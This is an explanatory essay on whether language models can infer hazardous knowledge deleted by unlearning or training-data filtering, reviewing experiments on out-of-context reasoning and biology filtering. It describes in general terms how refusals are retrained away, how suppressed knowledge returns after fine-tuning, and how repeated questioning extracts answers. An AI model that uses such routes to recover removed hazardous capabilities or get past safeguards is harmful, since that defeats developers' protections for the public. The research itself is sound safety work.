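# Can language models infer deleted hazardous knowledge from what they still know?

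## What deleting knowledge from a model means, and how it could be inferred again

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large amount of it. In the process it learns facts, including some its developers would rather it did not know. Capability removal means any attempt to leave a model without a given body of knowledge or skill. The two main methods are data filtering and unlearning. Data filtering leaves chosen documents or words out of the training text, so the model never reads them. Unlearning changes a model after training so that it no longer shows something it learned.

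Both methods target particular texts or topics, but facts often follow from one another, so a model that has lost one fact may still retain others that imply it. The protection that removal gives therefore depends partly on whether the model can infer the missing fact, and on whether better reasoning makes that easier.

### How a model stores facts and uses them

A language model stores what it knows in numbers, called weights or parameters, rather than in a table of facts where someone could delete a row. Training adjusts these weights until the model gives a high probability to the words that actually came next in its training text. A model that has read many times that Paris is the capital of France ends up with weights that make "Paris" a likely next word after "The capital of France is". Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, describe this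 as knowledge encoded within the parameters. The same weights also encode many other facts, which is much of why it is hard to delete one fact without affecting the others.

Software splits a typed question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes them using its own weights and information from earlier tokens. The network then outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. The model makes one pass for each token it writes, and each new token joins the input for the next pass. The larger of the two gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download, has 36 layers and 116.8 billion parameters and uses about 5.1 billion of those parameters for each token, according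 to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

A model has a fixed number of layers, so when it has to answer at once, it can't do more sequential steps of computation for a hard question than for an easy one. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this limit, because each step becomes part of the input to later passes. This written working is called the chain of thought, and developers now train models to produce it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that teaches models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond.

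A longer chain of thought can improve scores substantially. When gpt-oss-120b was switched from OpenAI's low reasoning setting to the high one, which lengthens the chain of thought, its score without tools on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 50.4 to 92.5 percent. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that relies more on recall, rose from 85.9 to 90.0 percent. MMLU left less room to improve, but the difference is roughly what we would expect if writing out intermediate steps helps most on problems that require reasoning.

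Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model does internally, without writing out intermediate steps. Researchers usually study it with multi-hop questions, where each hop is one lookup of a fact. "Who is the mother of the singer of this song?" takes two hops, from the song to the singer and then from the singer to the mother. The singer, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) treats such questions as a closed-book exam, in which the model must answer from what it memorised in training, without consulting documents. Latent reasoning in the strict sense also rules out writing down intermediate steps.

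According to the usual account, summarized in *Efficiently Learning Branching Networks for Multitask Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), a network's earlier layers find the bridge entity and its later layers use it for the second lookup. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that entities from different hops can be read from the network's internal states across many layers, so the real process is probably less orderly.

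### Unlearning, filtering and the reasons for them

Unlearning starts with a trained model and a set of texts to forget. In the standard framework, as Qiu and colleagues describe it, the ideal result would behave like a model retrained from scratch without those texts. Retraining a large model for every deletion costs too much, so researchers settle for a model that stops reproducing the unwanted content and keeps everything else.

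One deletion technique, gradient ascent, reverses training on the unwanted text, making the model less likely to produce it. Another, representation misdirection, pushes the network's internal activity on a topic towards random noise. A cruder approach trains the model to reply "I don't know" to questions on the topic, which need not remove any knowledge.

Filtering removes hazardous material before the model is trained. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Anthropic in which a classifier scored every training document for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers dropped the documents above a threshold and trained a model from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, while scores on ordinary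 subjects did not drop significantly. Guessing gives 25 percent, so filtering removed a third of the model's lead over guessing. Because that lead was only 8.7 points before filtering, the result is better evidence that filtering can be selective than that it protects a model with real expertise.

Filters can also remove single tokens instead of whole documents, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Every removal method has a forget domain, the knowledge it should remove, and a retain domain, the knowledge it should leave intact.

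Developers are interested in removing knowledge from models because some of it is dual-use, meaning it can serve both legitimate research and serious harm. The usual safeguard is to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still has the knowledge, and users keep finding prompts that get past refusals. The problem is worse with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the refusals away, and the developer can't recall the model. A model that lacks the knowledge can't reveal it even if its refusals fail. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests this idea on open-weight language models, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering pretraining data to justify releasing weights openly.

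Which developers filter what is harder to establish. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that filtering for dual-use capabilities is widely used in production models. OpenAI has made one of the clearer statements among language-model developers, saying that it filtered the gpt-oss training data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, and reused filters from its earlier model GPT-4o. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two open models for biology, left large sets of viral sequences out of their training data. Anthropic described an experiment in its 2025 post but did not claim that released Claude models depend on it.

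Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told Fortune (2025) that the big companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it". The 2026 documentation does little to settle the question. OpenAI writes that safety classifiers help keep harmful or sensitive content out of GPT-5.6's training, and gives sexual material involving minors as its example. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions safety filtering of public datasets in general terms, and Anthropic describes how it cleaned and filtered data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in similarly general terms.

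ITPro reported that Anthropic tried to reduce the cyber performance of Claude Opus 4.7 during training. For Opus 5, released in July 2026, the company withheld training focused on cyber tasks, but the model's cyber performance still rose, which Anthropic attributed to broader improvement. Quartz (2026) reported that in one test Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4 percent of the time, against 80 percent for the company's more cyber-capable Mythos 5, though it was much weaker at turning them into working exploits. Withholding specialised practice is a much weaker step than filtering out a subject, and a model that has read large amounts of ordinary code has plenty to build on directly, so these results don't necessarily show that the model recovered removed knowledge.

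### Suppressed, supplied again, or inferred

If a developer tries to remove some knowledge from a model and the model later produces it, the knowledge may never have left. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that methods based on fine-tuning (further training on a small, chosen dataset) typically mask capabilities without eliminating them. They cite studies in which a little fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text brought unlearned knowledge back. Unrelated text cannot have taught the model the missing facts, so the natural explanation is that the knowledge had been suppressed, meaning that it stayed in the weights but no longer came out in reply to direct questions.

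Someone may also put the knowledge back. A user can paste a document into the prompt, a search tool can fetch one, or a person with the weights can train the model further on the missing material. Maiwald and colleagues tried further training with models that read protein sequences instead of prose. Filtering had made the models worse on viral proteins, and fine-tuning on the removed families restored almost all of the lost performance. The computing time cost about $80 even for the largest model they tested. This is an important limit on filtering as a safeguard, but the models did not infer the missing knowledge, since the experimenters supplied it in the training data.

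In the remaining case, recomposition, the model infers the removed fact or skill from knowledge it still holds. Barez and colleagues count this among the basic obstacles to using unlearning for safety, since a model may combine benign knowledge into the capability a developer meant to delete. Their paper is a survey of open problems, and it supports this point more by argument than by measurement. The argument also applies to filtering training data. Unlearning ideally produces a model that behaves as if it had never seen the unwanted texts, which is also what a perfect filter would produce. If the remaining texts imply the missing fact, even that model could still infer it.

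Recomposition is hard to tell from suppression by looking at a model's answers alone. If an unlearned model gives a deleted fact when asked, the removal failed, but the model may have either inferred the fact from its remaining knowledge or retrieved a copy that was never erased. Testers can compare deleted facts that the remaining knowledge implies with deleted facts that it doesn't. If both come back equally often, inference is a poor explanation.

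Experiments are cleaner when the model was never trained on the fact, because it has no stored copy to recover. This is easy to arrange with invented people and places, but a filter on real text always misses something. The classifier that Chen and colleagues chose scored 0.94 out of 1 on a standard accuracy measure, but the test documents were synthetic and less messy than the text it had to sort in practice. If a model trained on filtered text still produces a fact that was meant to be removed, it may have learned the fact from a document the filter missed rather than inferred it.

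### A family with one missing fact

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example with invented people. A model has learned that Camila's child is Wyatt, that Wyatt's father is Xavier, and that Camila's husband is Xavier. A developer makes the model unlearn the first fact but leaves the other two, the supporting facts.

Someone now asks the model who Camila's child is. If the model is allowed to write out its reasoning, it can state that Camila's husband is Xavier, then that Xavier is Wyatt's father, and conclude that Wyatt is Camila's child. It has to recall only one stored fact for each of the first two steps, and it can read both facts in its own text when it draws the conclusion.

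If the model must answer at once, its first word has to be "Wyatt", so it must work out the answer before writing anything. It has to get from Camila to Xavier, carry Xavier forward as a pattern of internal activity, and get from Xavier to Wyatt in the remaining layers. Xavier, who never appears in the output, is the bridge entity. The training text may also have only ever started from Wyatt and named his father. A model that can complete that sentence may not be able to start from Xavier and name his son.

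Latent recomposition therefore requires that the supporting facts remain in the model and are enough to reach the conclusion, and that the model can combine them in a single pass.

The first of these is harder to prevent than the example suggests. Deleting the marriage as well removes the route through Xavier, but if Wyatt has a sister and the model retains the fact that Camila is the sister's mother, it can still infer the conclusion. Wu and colleagues call removal *deep unlearning* if it blocks every such deduction. The more routes there are, the more harmless facts must be deleted along with the target. Some routes don't depend on family relationships. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark for this problem, sorts the routes back to an unlearned fact into six kinds, including another name for the same thing, a general rule applied to a particular case, and the elimination of every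 alternative.

The remaining facts may not be enough to infer the deleted one. Wyatt could be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, in which case the inference would be reasonable but wrong. The example works because its rules say that a husband's child is also the wife's. Real subjects seldom have rules like that, and the knowledge that worries developers is often closer to a skill than to a fact. Barez and colleagues also draw this distinction, saying that a capability emerges from many pieces of knowledge working together, perhaps across several fields. That gives a model more material to recombine, but it also requires more pieces to be present and correct.

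A model that writes out a chain of thought doesn't have to join the facts in one pass, because it can take one hop at a time. A model that can't connect Camila to Wyatt without writing out its reasoning may do it easily in three lines of text. The developer can also inspect those lines, at least while the model runs on the developer's own servers.

Researchers who accept all of this can still disagree about how well removal will work, depending on which condition they expect to fail. One view is that models that reason better will rebuild more of what developers take out, so any removal that spares the surrounding field will become less effective over time. Another is that filtering before training can last, because a broad enough filter removes the supporting facts along with the target and leaves no suppressed copy to find. A third is that hidden inference is too unreliable to be the main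 concern, and that the practical risk is what models can work out when they are free to write out their reasoning.

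## The view that stronger reasoning wears removal down

People who expect removal to weaken over time think the problem in the Camila and Wyatt example is much worse in a technical subject, which has far more connections between facts than a family tree. A developer could remove every document that states a dangerous fact and still leave much ordinary scientific writing that bears on it indirectly.

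A model that reasons well can infer the conclusion from fewer and vaguer pieces of that evidence than a weak model, which may need the conclusion almost spelled out. If so, a filter that works on this year's model could fail on next year's, even if both train on the same text. The developer can remove more text, but each round also takes out more knowledge that people have good reasons to want.

### Dangerous capabilities from harmless parts

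Barez and colleagues come closest to stating this view outright. They write that unlearning's effectiveness at removing harmful knowledge "is limited by models' inherent ability to reconstruct capabilities", and conclude that unlearning can't fully solve the problem.

Barez and colleagues base their case partly on a contrast with privacy. They consider the most viable use of unlearning to be deleting personal data on request, where the target is a set of identifiable records. A dangerous capability has no clear boundary, and deleting the harmless knowledge behind it damages whatever else depends on that knowledge. For instance, a model that has lost its detailed understanding of security vulnerabilities may also fail to recognise and avoid them.

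They therefore want testers to check whether a model can repeat deleted text and also to look for ways it could recreate the capability by combining what it still knows. For example, a model might rebuild a security exploit from basic programming concepts. This is sensible advice, but nobody has a list of all the combinations to try.

They go further and suggest that unlearning one route to a dangerous result could lead a model to develop others that are harder to detect. They don't support this with an experiment, and it isn't obvious why deleting one route would teach a model another. It seems more likely that the other route was available all along and that testers had no reason to look for it while the easy one worked.

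### Removing a whole school subject

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* by asking what a developer would have to delete. They distinguish the information in a particular training document from latent information, meaning patterns that a model learns across many documents. A developer can find and delete a particular document, but can't remove latent information this way because it has no single location in the dataset.

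Suppose a developer wants an image generator that can't draw Spider-Man. Deleting the copyrighted pictures isn't enough, because photographs of people in Halloween costumes remain. To be safe, the developer could delete everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might work, but it would ruin the model for most other purposes. Bogen and colleagues think any line between these extremes will be hard to draw and possibly arbitrary.

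As a safety example, they write that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough information to derive formulas for toxic molecules. To prevent that inference, a developer would have to remove all of high school chemistry, which they consider likely to be overbroad. They warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X", because the ability to generalise that makes a model useful also lets it infer what was removed.

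This argument shows only that no guarantee is possible. A conclusion can follow from a curriculum even if nobody who studies it ever draws that conclusion. The axioms of arithmetic imply a vast number of theorems that nobody has proved. High school chemistry likewise permits an enormous number of formulas, and someone still has to work out which ones matter. Bogen and colleagues themselves point out that having a formula isn't enough to make the molecule. A developer can make misuse harder without blocking everything a perfect reasoner could deduce, but the argument gets stronger as models get closer to perfect reasoning.

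Their illustration with a real model is also less worrying than the chemistry example. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, can still draw something that looks like Mickey Mouse. But its training images included personal photographs in which Mickey appeared, so this is closer to a filter missing something than to a model inferring it.

### Connecting the dots

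Much of the experimental case for this view goes back to Treutlein, Choi and colleagues' *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They ask whether, after dangerous knowledge is censored from training data, an LLM could "infer the censored knowledge by piecing together" the implicit hints that remain.

They call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from separate training documents when none of them is in the prompt, and it is inductive when the model has to combine many observations. Each experiment has a hidden value, *z*. The researchers use *z* to generate training documents, each of which gives only indirect evidence about it. They also generate test questions that look quite different from the documents and that the model can answer reliably only if it has learned *z*. They then fine-tune a model on the documents and ask it the questions,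 with no documents in the prompt and no chain of thought.

In the Locations task, the hidden value is the identity of a city. The researchers chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and gave each a code name such as "City 50337". They wrote questions about the distance or compass direction between each coded city and 500 known ones, all at least 2,000 kilometres from it so that a nearby city couldn't give away the answer. They shifted each distance at random by up to 200 kilometres so that the model couldn't match figures it had memorised. With several phrasings of each question and some comparisons among the coded cities, this came to 25,225 training examples, or 5,045 per city. None of them revealed which real city a code name stood for.

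Each example gives the model little information about the city's location. If City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, it could be anywhere on a large circle around Sydney. A second distance narrows this to roughly two places, and a third usually identifies the city. A person could do this with a globe and some string. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make its distance predictions more accurate, and treating City 50337 as Paris is a good way to do that, even though fine-tuning includes no explicit procedure for locating the city.

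After fine-tuning, the GPT-3.5 models predicted distances to new faraway cities with an average error of 283 kilometres. When asked which city a code name stood for, they answered correctly 56 percent of the time. On questions about local food, with five options and wrong answers from nearby countries, they put 57 percent probability on the right dish, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The food questions require an extra step, because the model has to get from the code name to the country and then from the country to the food.

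The other four tasks gave more mixed results:

- **Parity Learning** had eight hidden variables, each equal to 0 or 1. Each example showed only whether the sum of four to six of them was odd or even. When asked for a variable directly, GPT-3.5 put 80 percent probability on the right value on average, against 50 percent for guessing.
- **Functions** gave inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions under meaningless names. GPT-3.5 could write correct code for most of the simple ones, and in a separate run it coped with constants as large as x + 883. But it couldn't identify x + 5, for which it often answered x + 2 or x + 3, although it managed x − 1 about 65 percent of the time.
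- **Coins** gave the results of single coin flips. The models were poor at stating a coin's exact bias. However, those trained on a coin with an 80 percent bias favoured that answer more strongly than those trained on a 70 percent coin, and the researchers could use this to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. Telling the two biases apart with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have pooled a lot of examples.
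- **Mixture of Functions** used two functions at a time and didn't name either. GPT-3.5 did better than the baseline at identifying the pair, but still did poorly.

The researchers also tried putting up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. GPT-3.5 did worse this way on all five tasks, and essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. They didn't let it write out its reasoning, so the result is weak evidence of what it could do with a chain of thought. But the result does suggest that the fine-tuned models had worked out the hidden values during training, rather than recalling the examples and solving the problem when asked. Evans, one of the researchers, also says in the primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026) that some of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model learns to compress the data.

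A model could infer a removed fact during training. No chain of thought would show the inference, and a classifier that checks documents one at a time would have had nothing to flag, since no document stated the fact.

### Whether stronger models infer more

GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues ran on both models. They did not run the Functions task on GPT-4 because fine-tuning it was expensive. On three of the four, GPT-4 was no better at the training task, so its advantage came from inferring more from what it had learned. We would expect this if better reasoners recover more from the same text.

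But two models are not enough to establish a trend, and the researchers note that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may differ in architecture and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them. They also ran Parity Learning on two sizes of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model. The 8-billion-parameter version was better at stating the hidden values, while the 70-billion-parameter version was better at some of the tasks that used them. All of these models are now old, and Evans notes that recent models are much better than GPT-3 at multi-hop reasoning. Current models might well score higher, but multi-hop recall is a different ability, so they might not.

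In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested another kind of inference, called abduction. Abduction is inferring the most plausible explanation for some observations, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits without demonstrating them. They then showed each model a conversation in one chatbot's style and asked for that chatbot's name.

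GPT-4o could reliably identify only Pangolin. After seeing Axolotl's vowel-heavy answers, it gave the name Axolotl less often than with no examples. GPT-4o mini struggled with all three names. In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in stages on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. Models previously trained on the chatbot descriptions adopted this pattern more strongly than models that weren't.

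Abduction matters because filling a gap in a subject often means guessing what would explain the surrounding evidence. But this experiment gave the models the right explanation during training, then tested whether they could recover it from examples. That should be easier than producing an explanation that a developer has removed, yet GPT-4o did it for only one of the three chatbots.

Deduction from memorised facts is also patchy. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* tests whether models that learned a < b and b < c in training can conclude that a < c when neither fact is in the prompt. The models mostly did better than chance but did not reason consistently. Asking in several different ways made it possible to extract the right answer, which could help a patient attacker.

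*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several other follow-up experiments on how narrow training changes a model's general behaviour. In one, a model fine-tuned on examples of insecure code could then state that the code it writes is insecure. In another, a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds behaved in general as if it came from the 19th century. Both models drew a broad conclusion from narrow evidence. However, the model trained on bird names had presumably already read a great deal about the 19th century, so these experiments don't show that a model could reconstruct a subject that a developer had removed.

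### From a hidden city to a technical subject

The same issue affects the city experiment. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined what fine-tuning changes inside Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, using several earlier tasks including Locations and Functions. They found that fine-tuning often simply pushes the model's internal activity in one nearly constant direction, called a steering vector. When they trained only a steering vector and left the model's weights unchanged, the model did at least as well on the Locations and Functions test questions as it did after fine-tuning.

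Their explanation, a rough hypothesis, is that the model already has an internal representation of the right city or function, and training pushes the model towards it. Everything the model knows about the city then becomes available through its code name. On this account, the model in the original experiment already knew what Paris is like and only had to learn that City 50337 was another name for it.

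How much this weakens the case against removal depends on what the developer has removed. If the missing fact is a link between two things the model still knows about, as with Camila and Wyatt, the city experiment is a reasonable analogy, because it also shows a model forming a link to something familiar. If the developer has removed most of a field, the model may have no existing representation to steer towards. The function x + 883 is probably the closest example of an unfamiliar answer in these experiments, and even that only combines addition with an ordinary number. None of the experiments shows a model building a technical concept that its training left out.

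Familiarity can also lead a model to the wrong answer. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even when Treutlein and colleagues supplied distances to nearby Turkish cities. They used famous cities in the main experiment to avoid this problem. A removed technical detail is likely to be more like Ankara than a famous city such as Paris, because filtering makes it rarer in the training text while better-known alternatives remain.

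The training data in these experiments was also unusually helpful. Every example in Locations concerned a coded city, and the model couldn't predict the distances well without learning where that city was. The model was also told that each code stood for a real city and that it had access to the real names. Ordinary text creates much less pressure to infer missing facts. A filtered dataset doesn't mark where facts are missing, and a model can become very good at predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook without working out a fact that the textbook omits.

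Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on special datasets. They say ordinary pretraining data could make inference harder, because it contains so many irrelevant documents, or easier, because it is more varied. Both effects are plausible, and the experiments don't show which is larger. This is a serious gap in the argument, since developers filter ordinary text.

Harmless technical literature may also be compatible with several answers that only a laboratory experiment could tell apart, whereas a set of distances can determine a city's position. A better reasoner could list those answers more quickly but couldn't tell by reasoning alone which was right.

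Technical knowledge also has many parts, and a model may need to get most of them right at once. In Functions, the researchers tested whether GPT-3.5 could combine functions it had learned separately. It beat the baseline by only 6 percent when applying one function to the output of another, and by 20 percent when adding or subtracting their outputs. The researchers described this as a weak ability to combine hidden values, and thought that models at the time were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

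Suppose a task requires ten removed facts and a model infers each one independently, with the 56 percent success rate from the city experiment. It would get all ten right about 0.3 percent of the time. If its success rate for each fact rose to 95 percent, that figure would rise to about 60 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real facts are related and a user can check some of the answers. But recomposition could follow a similar pattern, looking negligible for several generations of models and then becoming practical fairly quickly. This possibility is probably the best reason to take the view seriously while the direct evidence is so limited.

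The number of hints matters too. Treutlein and colleagues gave the model about 5,000 examples for each city, all relevant and roughly consistent. A filter that drops documents about a dangerous subject would also drop many of the hints, and the few that remained would be scattered among billions of unrelated pages. The researchers left the question of how few examples would be enough to future work. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with the same number of hints, but nobody tested whether it could manage with fewer. So the claim that better reasoners need fewer hints, on which this view largely depends, is mostly an extrapolation.

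## The view that removal at the data stage can last

People who expect filtering to last distinguish hiding knowledge from never supplying it. A model that never read a fact has no suppressed copy to uncover, so anyone who wants the fact from it must either teach it the fact or rely on the model to infer it. On this view, inferring the fact is much harder than the family example suggests.

### Why competence is more than a chain of facts

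Unlike the fact about Camila and Wyatt, which follows strictly from two others, a lot of technical knowledge can't be deduced from other facts. Someone could know how yeast feeds, what gluten does and how heat moves through a loaf, and still not know how wet to make a dough with a particular flour. Bakers learned that by trying, and a model that never read what they found would have trouble working it out.

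*Deep Ignorance* offers a version of this argument to explain why filtering out specialised biology seemed to work well, when other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke. It suggests that toxicity is a tendency, which a model can show without knowing any particular facts, while scientific knowledge is "precise in nature and arises only from a small subset of training documents". This is a hypothesis, and the part about harmful tendencies was tested only on models with 1.7 billion parameters.

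Mistakes also accumulate over a long inference, much as they do when a task needs ten removed facts at once. They do more damage in an inference, because one early mistake gives every later step a false premise. An expert would often notice an absurd intermediate result, but a model that has never read about the subject has less to check its results against, and a user who needs its help probably can't check them either.

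This argument is weaker where guesses are easy to check. Running a computer program often reveals a wrong guess immediately, so a model can keep guessing until something works. The view therefore seems more plausible for laboratory subjects than for programming.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

The main experimental support comes from *Deep Ignorance*, for which researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They wanted the models to lack specialised knowledge of biology related to biological threats but keep all other knowledge.

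The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from scientific papers on the target topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data, and about 92 percent of the web documents did. In the second stage, a small classifier scores the remaining documents and drops those above a threshold. Even the most compute-intensive version of the filter added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training.

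On a test set that included web pages, the term list flagged 98 percent of the target documents, but more than half of everything it flagged was harmless. Many of the terms are ordinary vocabulary in virology and immunology. A filter this broad probably removes some of the supporting facts along with the target, as a good filter should under this view.

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more scientific papers and instructions. The researchers compared an unfiltered model with two main filtered versions. The strong filter removed every document that the term list flagged, which was 8.4 percent of the web documents and 9.4 percent of the later mixture. The weak filter used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the later mixture, so it removed only 5.0 percent of that mixture. All the models trained on the same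 number of tokens, so the filtered models didn't know less just because they had less training text.

### Screening out lucky guesses

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions as a harmless stand-in for knowledge that would help someone cause a biological disaster. Each question has four options, so guessing should get 25 percent right.

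In practice, a model can do much better than that without knowing any of the biology. Always picking the longest answer is correct 46 percent of the time. When the researchers showed three larger models the options without the questions, the models chose correctly between 50 and 55 percent of the time. The researchers then removed the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly this way, which left 868.

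They also made a harder version, called a cloze test, from 1,076 of the original questions. Software pairs the question with one candidate answer at a time, so the model is never given the options together. The software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts for the answer's length, and counts the most probable candidate as the model's choice.

| Model | Screened multiple choice (%) | Cloze test (%) | MMLU (%) |
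|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

General knowledge, as measured by MMLU, hardly changed. Compared with the unfiltered model, the model with the strong filter scored about half a point lower on average across MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading, and the model with the weak filter scored slightly higher.

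The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the cloze test, which is evidence against recomposition. A filtered model could score above chance because the filter missed a document, because the options gave the answer away, or because the model inferred the answer from the biology it still knew. A score near chance means that none of these happened often, so the models can't have inferred many of the answers.

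The multiple-choice result is less clear, because 34 or 35 percent is well above chance. Clues left in the answer options could explain much of the difference. A question stayed in the test if even one of the three screening models got it wrong, and the published percentages imply that the best of them could still answer about 34 percent of the remaining questions from the options alone. Inference from general biology could also explain some of the difference, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

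The researchers checked whether the filtered models scored lower simply because they were unused to multiple-choice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one further on almost 99,000 question documents, after removing any that the term list flagged. Both models gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

Another experiment, which failed, is a reason not to read too much into small changes in these scores. The researchers mixed deliberately false biology documents into the training data, hoping to make the models even more ignorant, but the filtered models' scores often went up. False documents shouldn't teach true facts, so the researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions.

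### What the scores leave out

The cloze test had little room to show an effect, since even the unfiltered model, which had read the relevant material, scored only 36 percent. The researchers also didn't establish whether the remaining text implied the answers. Some questions ask what a particular experiment found, which a model may be unable to infer even with perfect reasoning. The screening may also have removed some of the questions whose answers were easiest to infer, because a model can sometimes pick the right option as the only one that makes biological sense. The filtered models still scored between 49 and 57 percent on the removed questions.

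A more serious limit is that these models were weak. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, and the models were not competitive with other open models of similar size. They scored about 45 percent on MMLU, roughly half of gpt-oss-120b's score. They were not trained with reinforcement learning to produce a chain of thought, and the tests scored their answers directly. The results are good evidence that a 6.9-billion-parameter model of this kind didn't rebuild the missing biology in its forward passes. They provide little evidence about a much larger model, which would have learned far more of the surrounding science, or about a model trained to reason at length.

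### Resistance to further training

*Deep Ignorance* also tested how well the filtered models' ignorance lasted under further training on text related to the removed subject. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

A second test, which trained the models on unrelated text, gives better evidence for the claim that a filtered model has nothing to uncover. The training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on a chosen topic, but it left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The filtered models therefore apparently had little or no suppressed knowledge to revive.

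Further training on the missing material can undo filtering, and the researchers accept that 10,000 steps is not a large amount in absolute terms.

They also note that a filtered model can still use information in its prompt, and that filtering doesn't reliably stop toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. The researchers used an existing benchmark as their target and didn't try to decide which biology a model should be allowed to know, as a developer would have to.

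### What developers have found

Developers have published few results that could confirm or contradict this. *Deep Ignorance* notes that no company that mentions filtering gives precise details of what it removed or how it judged success. Biderman, who had the idea for the study, said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive and slow.

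Anthropic's experiment is the main exception. Its filter removed a third of the model's lead over guessing on questions about weapons, much less than in the cloze result above. The gap between the two experiments is smaller on the screened multiple-choice questions, where the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed only 42 to 50 percent of the lead. How completely a filter seems to work therefore depends a good deal on the form of the question.

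Chen and colleagues also found that a better classifier doesn't necessarily make a better filter. They compared six ways of spotting harmful documents, and the most accurate was a large model given written instructions. When they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect their synthetic test documents didn't represent real ones well. Aggressive filtering mainly reduced the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. They left it to future work to measure how much of the lost knowledge further training or prompting could restore.

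Neil Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford, and Alec Radford tested a much broader removal in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. The models also answered common health questions in their own words. Another language model graded the answers from models trained with token filtering as ten times less correct than those from the unfiltered model.

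Medicine depends heavily on biology, so a model that could easily infer one from the other should have done better. The written answers also gave the models some room to reason in text. But these models were even smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and they were trained to chat, not to reason through hard problems.

Rathi and Radford filter individual words because a model can learn from fragments in otherwise harmless documents. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English text, picked up some basic French from phrases that English writers had quoted. GPT-2 learned this French from its training data rather than recomposing it from other knowledge, but such a leak may be just as bad for a developer who wants removal to last. A filter that misses a small share of a subject could leave the model with enough to build on.

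Rathi and Radford tried two ways of removing a word. The first lets the model read the word but never trains the model to predict it, and the second replaces the word with a placeholder. The first method keeps the sentence coherent, but they warn that the model may still form a useful internal representation of the word. They cite the city experiment of Treutlein and colleagues as a reason for concern.

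### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Some researchers try to get the benefits of filtering without finding every dangerous document. They train the model on the dangerous material but steer what it learns from that material into a small set of parameters, which they delete after training.

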